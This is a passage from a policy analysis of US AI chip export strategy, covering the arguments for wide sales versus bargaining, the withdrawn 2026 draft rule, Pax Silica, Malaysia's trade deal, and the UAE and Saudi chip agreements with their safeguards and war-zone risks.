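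The administration's answer is to sell chips, models and applications together. This makes mixing less likely but may put off buyers who fear dependence. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, tried to reassure them in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He promised an ecosystem that would work with local technology and said the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in". If buyers such as India can switch suppliers easily, buying American is safer for them, but the lasting market share that Sacks and Krishnan want is less certain.

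### Partners only, or China too

Supporters of wide sales disagree about China. Some would sell generously to partners but keep advanced chips from China. Sacks took this position in June 2025, saying that the United States did not want its advanced semiconductors going to "our global adversaries". The America First Policy Institute would also require location checks on exported chips and stop supported data centers from renting capacity to Chinese companies. It would base scrutiny on the size of a shipment and the risk of diversion, rather than rank countries as the Diffusion Rule did.

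Supporters of this version differ on who counts as a partner. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, would give priority to close allies such as Israel, Japan and South Korea, while Kratsios's offer in New Delhi was much broader. In *American AI Exports Program* (2025), the foundation also asks that any participating company disclose its ownership if a foreign adversary controls at least 10 percent of it, or 5 percent in sensitive industries such as health care.

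Nvidia's version of the case includes selling to China. Huang told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are there, and argued that if they can't buy Nvidia chips, they will write for Huawei's. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models. On this reasoning, models tuned for Huawei's chips would spread to India, Africa and the Middle East, and Nvidia would eventually lose sales there too, because buyers would choose the chips that ran those models best. Huang said the United States should get the best chips first and have the most of them, and he did not ask for unrestricted sales.

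Patel doubted that Chinese chips made with older manufacturing technology could compete abroad, however well developers tuned models for them. Huang replied that design and software now matter more than transistors. By his figures, transistors improved by about 75 percent between two recent generations of Nvidia chips, while overall performance improved about fiftyfold. Patel also noted that Chinese rivals had overtaken Tesla and Apple even though both sold excellent products in China. Huang said that computing customers can't switch suppliers as easily as drivers change car brands. But the Chinese government can make customers switch anyway, and by September 2025 it had told the country's technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to Axios.

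The main drawback of selling to China is that the chips help Chinese developers build better models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called such sales self-defeating for anyone who wants American models to lead the market. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. Both effects can occur together, and they affect different American companies. When the Chinese model Kimi alarmed investors in July 2026, Huang said that "free AI should be great for hardware", according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Nvidia can profit from a popular Chinese model that runs on its chips, even if that model takes customers from Anthropic or OpenAI.

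## The case for bargaining country by country

People who favor bargaining would trade access to American chips for things the United States wants from other governments, rather than cap sales everywhere or leave them to the market. Sam Winter-Levy called this a strategy of leverage in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment. The article drew on dozens of interviews, including some with officials and analysts in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh.

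The Trump administration has described its policy in similar terms. In March 2026 the Commerce Department said it had "successfully advanced exports through our historic Middle East agreements" and was discussing "formalizing that approach", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest in the United States as part of deals for American chips.

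### What Washington could ask for

Supporters of bargaining disagree about what to ask for. Winter-Levy cited Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, who wanted to use access to chips as leverage only to make AI safer and more secure. A government that wanted a large number of chips might have to make data centers check who their customers are, keep a register of chips, protect model weights from theft and report AI incidents. Small buyers would not face these conditions.

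Others would ask for much more. Winter-Levy's examples include dropping Huawei, ending military exercises with China, hosting American forces and supporting American positions at the United Nations. For India, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested lower trade barriers, a switch from Russian to American oil and gas, and action against chip smuggling.

A buyer will give up only so much, however. Suppose a government values a data center with American chips at $10 billion and its best alternative, perhaps Chinese chips, at $7 billion. It should accept conditions that cost it up to $3 billion, but no more. If American negotiators use $2.5 billion of that on soybean purchases, they have only $500 million left for inspections and security. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy used soybeans as their example of a poor trade for advanced chips.

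The same arithmetic explains why supporters of bargaining want deals soon. If Huawei's chips improve until the alternative is worth $9 billion, the buyer will accept only $1 billion in conditions. Supporters of wide sales also expect Chinese competition to grow, but they conclude that the United States should sell quickly, and negotiations delay sales.

The shortage of American chips helps US negotiators for now. Nvidia loses little revenue from a refused sale if another customer is waiting, so Washington's threat to refuse is believable. Chip rentals weaken the negotiators' position, because a company that can rent American chips in a neighboring country may not need its own government to reach a deal. Washington therefore has the most leverage over governments that want large data centers on their own soil.

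### From a political agreement to a shipment

A deal usually starts with a political agreement, such as a joint statement or a memorandum of understanding. These documents generally create no legal obligations, though leaders may announce large numbers of chips and dollars. A trade agreement can bind both governments once it is in force, but they usually keep the right to withdraw.

A political agreement does not remove a license requirement under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to license the exports or change its rules, for example by moving the country to a different Country Group. An exporter that breaks the conditions of its license can face penalties. BIS can suspend or revoke a license without notice and can rewrite a rule with immediate effect, so the buyer never gets a permanent right to chips.

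BIS can write security conditions, such as limits on who may use a data center, into a license, but investment promises are harder to enforce. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, licenses that let Nvidia and the American chip company Cerebras supply the Gulf reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in the Gulf. If the investment doesn't arrive, Washington can withhold the next license, but it can't easily recover chips already in a foreign data center.

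Officials can limit this risk by dividing a deal into stages. If BIS licenses 100,000 chips in four equal shipments and waits for another quarter of the promised investment before releasing the next, a buyer that breaks its promise gets at most 25,000 chips it hasn't earned. Buyers have some reason to keep their promises even after the last shipment, because they will want newer chips within a few years.

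Bargaining country by country assumes that Washington has something to withhold. Where exporters can ship without a license, it has to impose a license requirement before it can offer to relax it. The November 2026 rule imposed one for five more countries, although BIS aimed the rule at Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Earlier that year, officials had considered requiring licenses worldwide.

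### The draft rule of early 2026

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, citing a document they had seen, described stricter conditions for larger clusters.

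| Size of the foreign cluster | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented it from linking them to others |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

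Reuters described investment and security guarantees as alternatives for the top tier, while Tom's Hardware reported that the largest buyers would need both. Tom's Hardware also gave the thresholds in Nvidia GB300s. A GB300 processor performs about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, nearly four times the H100's. By that measure, 200,000 GB300s equal roughly 760,000 H100s, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have capped a national validated end user at about 320,000 H100s in 2027.

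The draft was therefore looser than the Diffusion Rule for the biggest projects, since a buyer could negotiate for a cluster that the earlier rule would have prohibited. It was stricter for close allies, which the Diffusion Rule had largely exempted, because a large British or Japanese project would have had to be negotiated with the US government. The Diffusion Rule also never required anyone to invest in the United States.

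Tom's Hardware calculated that chips would become twice as expensive if the administration extended the Gulf's dollar-for-dollar matching to other countries. Reuters did not report matching as part of the draft. The calculation also overstates the cost, because a company that puts $1 billion into an American data center owns a share of it. If the investment earns two percentage points a year less than the company could have earned elsewhere, the condition costs it $20 million a year. A smaller company might still be unable to raise the extra billion.

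Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion to China and make the largest clusters more secure. But he thought its worldwide reach suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. A security rule would normally put the heaviest requirements where theft or diversion is most likely, but the reported tiers depended on the number of chips.

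The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after submitting it for review. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that no reason appeared on the government website. A former official told her the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security. In a fuller version of the story, a US official said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

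The department had also put itself in an awkward position by calling the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", because people familiar with the draft told Reuters that the draft seemed quite burdensome too. Nobody has publicly confirmed that this caused the withdrawal. The November 2026 rule left deals with other governments to separate negotiations.

### Pax Silica

The administration's main agreement with countries outside the Gulf is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories, and a separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35.

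NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the full declaration. The signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They also intend to keep their data centers and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The declaration offers access in exchange for distance from Chinese suppliers, but it sets no chip quantities or dates and does not define a trusted partner.

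Members still need licenses where the export regulations require them. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kazakhstan, which have all joined, are in regions where BIS imposed a license requirement in 2023. Officials might treat a member's application more favorably, but the declaration does not oblige them to.

On November 15, 2026, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They planned five working groups on subjects including advanced AI adoption and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* says they also want a joint list of technologies that need protection. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration is a form of political cooperation and doesn't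 create trade bans or treaty obligations. BIS issued its November rule four days later, under its own authority.

Washington is also offering money. In March, the State Department announced that it intended to provide $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It separately proposed up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that could help customs officers spot suspicious shipments. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved, or whether anyone had received the Panama award by mid-November.

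### Malaysia's trade agreement

The United States and Malaysia signed a much more detailed agreement in October 2025, and the text is available from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD. It mainly concerned tariffs, but Malaysia also agreed to align with all unilateral US export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. Malaysia would cooperate in restricting business with companies on the Entity List and, as far as practicable, facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years.

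Malaysia got little in return on chips. If the United States decided that Malaysia was cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when administering export controls. The word "may" lets the United States do nothing, whereas Malaysia's duties are written with "shall", which creates a legal obligation. The articles on security and investment contain no promise of licenses or of any quantity of chips. Either government could end the agreement with 180 days' notice.

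On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Trump's worldwide tariffs were not authorized by the emergency powers law he had used to impose them. Malaysia had made its concessions largely to get relief from those tariffs. In March its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". His government backed away from his statement the next day and then confirmed it, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, noted that neither government had given formal notice of termination.

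The agreement's legal status remains unclear. Fulcrum, a Singapore-based site on Southeast Asian affairs, argues that the security articles may survive because they did not rest on the tariff law. But Malaysia never ratified the agreement, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, and the text says it takes effect after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Washington had obtained a broad promise on export controls, but the promise lost much of its practical value within five months because the two governments had tied it to tariffs.

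### Unequal terms and short-lived promises

Governments notice when bargaining gives other countries better terms. One industry source told Winter-Levy that deals for specific numbers of chips would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much the United States trusts each country. The Diffusion Rule also caused offense by ranking countries. Supporters of bargaining can reply that a country could at least negotiate better terms, and that India would not have to accept the same limit as Malta. But a government can't easily tell what it has to do to get better terms, or whether its neighbor got more chips because of better security or better connections.

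Before President Trump took office, Winter-Levy predicted that Trump might not bargain hard with Gulf leaders because he had strong personal relationships with many of them. That forecast does not prove favoritism, but outsiders would struggle to detect any because federal law keeps most information about individual licenses confidential. Published criteria would help but would somewhat weaken Washington's leverage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested a compromise in which Washington would tell countries that they could earn better treatment but would not specify every reform it wanted.

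They were more worried about the government's capacity to negotiate. The Biden administration took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Dozens of such negotiations at once could produce bad deals, or a backlog long enough to halt exports unintentionally. This is a strong objection to the draft rule, which would have required permission for small clusters in friendly countries, but a much weaker one if Washington bargains only over the few largest projects. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred general rules for most countries, combined with deals for those that might side with either the United States or China.

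Deals are also easy to undo, since a new president or foreign government can abandon a predecessor's agreement. Malaysia's investment pledge covered ten years, longer than two presidential terms. Supporters value this flexibility because officials can tighten terms when they find smuggling or loosen them when older chips become less sensitive. But it is a risk for a company deciding whether to build a data center, which may spend billions on the building and then fail to get a license for the next generation of chips.

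### What the buyers want

Bhandari (2026), writing from an Indian perspective in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, although it wants American chips and its publicly supported computing capacity already relies on those from Nvidia and Google. He thinks that if India excludes Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it will do so for its own reasons, as it did when it limited Huawei's role in its telephone networks.

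Bhandari notes that some Indian companies might prefer cheap Chinese hardware, but Chinese suppliers have little to spare for now. American negotiators therefore have leverage in India, and Indian officials have good reason to reduce it by supporting domestic suppliers.

In Malaysia, critics called the trade agreement rushed and a threat to national sovereignty. RANE reports that they objected to a clause that would let Washington end the deal if Malaysia harmed American interests by making economic arrangements with a country such as China. Even Tengku Zafrul acknowledged, while still trade minister, that the agreement was lopsided, according to Griffith University.

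Governments that sign may also face opposition at home over what they offer in return. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

Some buyers have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the industry. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe still bargains weakly because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the European Union in June 2026 and described it as a source of secure supplies and business opportunities (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

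American officials know that buyers fear dependence. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, rejected the use of dependence as a weapon at India's signing ceremony in February, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). He was promoting an alternative to reliance on China, but a threat to withhold American chips also exploits dependence. Bhandari wants Washington to promise that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology that India has adopted. A credible promise would make Indian buyers more willing to choose American systems, but it would leave American negotiators with fewer threats to use in the next round of talks.

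## The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United States has gone furthest in bargaining over AI chips with the Gulf states. It agreed on a framework with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025, licensed large shipments that autumn, and in July 2026 allowed named buyers in the country to import advanced chips without a license. Saudi Arabia's main AI company received a license of the same size in 2025, but Saudi buyers did not receive a similar exemption.

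### The announcements of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The campus would cover 10 square miles and be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The department said the computing power was for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers.

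Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, the country's main buyer of American chips.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, according to the White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion. At that rate, the whole campus would cost $150 billion, and the matching American data centers another $150 billion.

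The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about 2.6 times its annual economic output, which Fortune (2025) puts at roughly $540 billion. A pledge this large makes the matching promise hard to check. An Emirati fund that already planned to buy into a data center in Texas could count the purchase toward both promises, and outsiders could not tell whether the chip deal had brought in any new money.

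The U.S. Department of Commerce's official announcement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, gave no number of chips. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and early reports said G42 would receive a fifth of them, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. Saudi Arabia's initial figure was much smaller. Fortune (2025) reported that week that Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, would receive 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

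### Licenses, chips and buildings

American companies operating in the UAE got chips before G42 did. Microsoft had brought in more than 21,000 Nvidia processors under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025 it obtained licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2020, according to The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025). Microsoft planned to ship the much more powerful GB300. If equivalence was measured by total processing performance (TPP), the licenses covered only about 5,000 GB300s, because an A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a GB300 about 60,000.

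Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued the first licenses under the May framework, for Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars. The licenses were for data centers with American links, and EnterpriseAM reported that G42 would get none of the initial shipments.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them. It said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements and would monitor compliance, so some of the details may have been unsettled when the department announced the approvals.

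Each authorization covered about 2.1 billion TPP, equivalent to roughly 133,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have limited a vetted foreign company to about 100,000 H100s in one country at the end of 2025. So G42's first big license exceeded that limit by about a third, though it covered a small part of what the campus would need.

Humain's plans give an idea of how many chips such a campus could hold. In October 2026 the company announced a program with Nvidia for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3.1 kilowatts per processor, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. At the same rate, 35,000 processors would need about 109 megawatts, and the full 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.6 million. Even at 500,000 chips a year, the campus would take more than three years to fill. Newer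 chips may draw more power, in which case it would hold fewer.

The first chips took about six months to arrive. On May 8, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said that a first batch had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, but he did not say how many (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*).

Construction has roughly kept to the original timetable. By December 8, 2026, Khazna, a G42 company that builds data centers, had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before customers can use the machines. The ambassador had promised 200 megawatts for 2026, but his embassy's website later advertised 500 megawatts for that year, which is out of reach.

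Saudi Arabia is further behind its goals than the UAE. On the day Humain received its license, it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the license covered less than 6 percent of them. Its program with Nvidia was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from the middle of 2027. Elon Musk also announced that his company xAI and Humain would develop a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia.

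### The UAE rule of July 10, 2026

Before the summer of 2026, each Emirati buyer depended on licenses that BIS could limit by quantity. BIS changed this with a three-step rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register.

BIS took the UAE out of Country Groups D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, which covers missile concerns. This relaxed several restrictions unrelated to AI, including limits on American support for Emirati drone programs. It also removed the reason exporters had needed a license to send AI chips there, since BIS had extended the chip controls to D:4 countries in 2023.

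BIS then added the UAE to A:5, the most favored group, for which it was not enforcing the chip license requirement. These two changes alone would have let almost anyone in the UAE buy advanced chips without a license.

To prevent that, BIS wrote the UAE back into the license requirement by name. An exporter still needs a license to send advanced computing items there unless the final recipient and every end user appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8. BIS also kept the requirement for less powerful data center chips.

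The list also determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for other sensitive goods such as satellites and some military equipment.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Available |
| G42 and Core42 | No license needed until April 6, 2027 | Not available |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | Available |
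| MGX, a state-backed investment company | License needed; BIS intends to review applications favorably | Not available |
| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations | License needed | Not available |

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, correcting press accounts of the change, pointed out that BIS had widened access to exceptions for recipients it approves by name but had left the underlying controls in place. Press coverage often made the change sound broader. AFP's *US eases export controls on UAE* (2026), for example, described it as removing barriers to sales of advanced AI chips and military items. A private hospital group in Dubai that wants its own rack of GB300s still needs a license. So does a state oil company, or a contractor that runs a data center for the Ministry of Defense, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations and government contractors from the approval it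 gave to agencies.

The change is large for the companies on the list, however. BIS set no maximum number of chips for them. The list also sets no security standard for data centers, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have required vetted companies to meet a detailed one. The conditions on G42's 2025 license should still apply to the chips it bought under that license. For later purchases, BIS relies on general export law, G42's other commitments and its own power to change the list. BIS expects only about 50 fewer license applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

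Approval does not override the controls on particular users and uses. For example, G42 may not knowingly pass its chips to a company on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking for signs of diversion even when the buyer is approved.

Other companies can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can vote on ordinary license applications, have no stated role. This makes approval faster and removes two agencies that might have asked technical questions about a data center's security.

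The approval of G42 and Core42, G42's cloud computing business, expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote that if the two do not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis noted that BIS did not define the phrase. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* cites people who told the Wall Street Journal that G42 plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors. American ownership would make it easier for US authorities to investigate and fine G42, but the chips and many of the people with access to them would still be in Abu Dhabi.

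### Saudi Arabia without an upgrade

Humain and G42 received equal licenses in November 2025, but their positions have differed since July. Saudi Arabia did not get a comparable list, and exporters still need a license under the 2023 controls to send advanced chips there. Humain must seek further approval from BIS once it has used its allowance.

American companies face the same difference. xAI is on the UAE list, so it can equip a data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, but the list does not cover its 500-megawatt project in Saudi Arabia.

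The November 2026 rule did little to close this gap. The license requirement had already applied to Saudi Arabia for three years, and the rule's new limits on serving Chinese companies apply to data centers in both Gulf countries.

Saudi Arabia is also much more exposed to delays in US export approvals, because it needs new licenses and G42 doesn't, at least until G42's approval runs out in April. Hancock reported in November that Gulf governments worry the upheaval at Nvidia after its chief executive's departure could make officials slower to approve exports.

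Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf partners. Saudi leaders can see from it what a closer partnership brings, which supporters of bargaining would consider an advantage, but they can't easily tell which part of the Emirati record earned the upgrade. BIS cited export controls and data security alongside military cooperation, investment and help in a war, so a government that improves only its data security may not get the same treatment.

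### G42, China and the safeguards

American officials were wary of G42 for years because it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By early 2024, G42 had said it was phasing out the equipment and had sold its Chinese investments. The UAE's ties to China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden, and a promise to cut those ties was one of the conditions of the 2025 framework.

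G42, or someone inside it, might move chips or model weights to China. Guards and locked server halls help prevent this. G42 might also keep the chips in place but let a Chinese customer use them remotely. To prevent that, an operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them.

G42 has accepted three sets of safeguards. In April 2024, G42 and Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership and an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

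The "Regulated Technology Environment" came next. This security regime for Emirati organizations that buy controlled American technology includes regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the State Department acknowledged in the spring of 2026 that G42's version was "already operational".

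The newest safeguard is a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy describes a pilot in which G42 uses cryptography to track every job on its clusters and lets American partners see in real time who is using the chips. If it works as described, the system would address remote use by Chinese customers, which a count of chips cannot detect. But its value depends on the identity checks behind it, because a log can accurately show that a company in Singapore trained a model without showing that a Chinese company owns the Singapore company.

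The embassy described the system more confidently than American officials did. The State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. The department's Jacob Helberg praised it and called it "a voluntary framework". If the system stays voluntary, G42 can switch it off without breaking a rule. BIS could respond by refusing to renew the company's approval when it expires in April 2027. The expiry date gives Washington leverage over G42 that it lacks over the American companies and Emirati agencies on the list, whose approvals have no end date.

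American involvement in running the campus is probably a stronger protection than any promise. G42 builds the data centers, but it operates the campus with American companies, and the intended tenants include OpenAI. An American cloud company has its own staff and security systems, and it risks prosecution at home if it helps a forbidden customer. The protection is weaker where G42 runs its own clusters, and the July rule lets G42 buy any number of chips for them. Emirati agencies, including the armed forces, can also import chips directly.

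BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. One officer can't routinely inspect both a campus designed for more than a million chips and the other trade through one of the world's busiest shipping hubs, so auditors and the companies themselves will do most of the routine work. It matters a good deal who appoints the auditors and whether they report to the US government or to G42.

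Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data center secure. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, took the opposite view after the US raised the UAE's export status, saying the change would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Al Kaissi has an obvious interest in the answer, and the public record does not yet show which of them is right.

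BIS could help settle the matter by publishing a few figures. Exporters' filings show how many chips left for listed buyers, so an independent auditor could check that total against the serial numbers of the machines on site. Auditors could also trace a random sample of large customers to their ultimate owners and compare the results with the usage logs. A report that found no violations would mean little unless BIS also disclosed how many inspections it had made and whether inspectors could choose the sites and dates. It would also be informative if BIS refused an applicant or removed a company from the list and explained why.

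The investment promise needs a different test. The two governments could publish a list of the American data centers that Emirati money has financed since May 2025, with each one's capacity and commitment date. So far, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports only that the UAE has "reaffirmed" its commitment (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

### Why Washington upgraded the UAE

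BIS gave mostly military and diplomatic reasons for the July rule. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status only India shared at the time. BIS also credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. It added that Emirati investment in the United States exceeded $1 trillion and that the UAE had become a regional leader in export controls.

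Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had sought chips for years and approached the White House directly after the operation began, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in The Jerusalem Post. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defense partner in 2016.

Rewarding an ally with chips in wartime is a form of bargaining, but it differs from trading access only for better security. The UAE had already given much of its help when the rule took effect. Washington may have strengthened the alliance and encouraged other governments to help in future, but it also gave up a concession it could have traded for something it still needed, such as a binding version of the monitoring system.

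Some members of Congress suspected a corrupt motive. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic representative from California, cited financial ties between Tahnoon and President Trump and said of the upgrade, "It smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme." The White House denied any conflict of interest.

BIS's stated reasons could explain the upgrade without any private motive, and a financial tie does not prove that it influenced the decision. Still, Tahnoon controls both Emirati companies that BIS approved by name, and BIS singled out MGX, which he chairs, for favorable treatment. The eight American companies on the list gained more lasting rights than G42 did, which suggests a broader commercial purpose. If BIS published its criteria for choosing companies, outsiders could check whether others with equally good security received the same treatment.

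### Data centers in a war zone

The war with Iran showed that an enemy could destroy a data center in the Gulf, a risk that had received less attention than theft and diversion in the debate over the deals. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March 2026 the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

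In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. American forces nearby can help defend the campus, but their presence also gives Iran a reason to target the area.

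By September the UAE was revising its plans. Reuters' sources said that the first gigawatt would go ahead with added protection, while the rest of the capacity would probably move to sites across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, space inside mountains for the most sensitive data, drone interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

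Spreading the data centers out reduces the damage from a single attack but makes oversight harder. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, one successful strike would destroy at most a tenth of the capacity, but inspectors would have ten perimeters to check and ten sets of staff to vet. An attack could also make it harder to account for the chips, because an operator might write off missing machines as destroyed.

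The main reasons for building in the Gulf anyway are energy and money. American developers struggle to find enough electricity at home, while the UAE can offer nuclear, solar and gas power and pay for construction. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, one of the campus's partners, said he did not know how the United States could win the AI race without partners that have capital and energy and will reinvest "dollar for dollar" in America. But the UAE's power supply is also limited, and at full capacity the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

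Supporters also value the location. The Commerce Department says that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, close enough for fast service. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip over that distance takes about 32 milliseconds, compared with 130 milliseconds for a customer 13,000 kilometers away. Saving a tenth of a second could help with live conversation or controlling machines, but it hardly matters when a model takes half a minute to write a report or weeks to train.

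Matching investment only partly addresses the concern about placing so much computing power abroad, because it can pay for a second gigawatt in the United States without supplying the chips to fill it. At Humain's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi needs about 320,000 processors. As long as Nvidia can't meet demand, some of those would otherwise have gone to customers elsewhere. If American companies come to depend on the campus, the UAE will also gain leverage, since it controls the land and the power supply.

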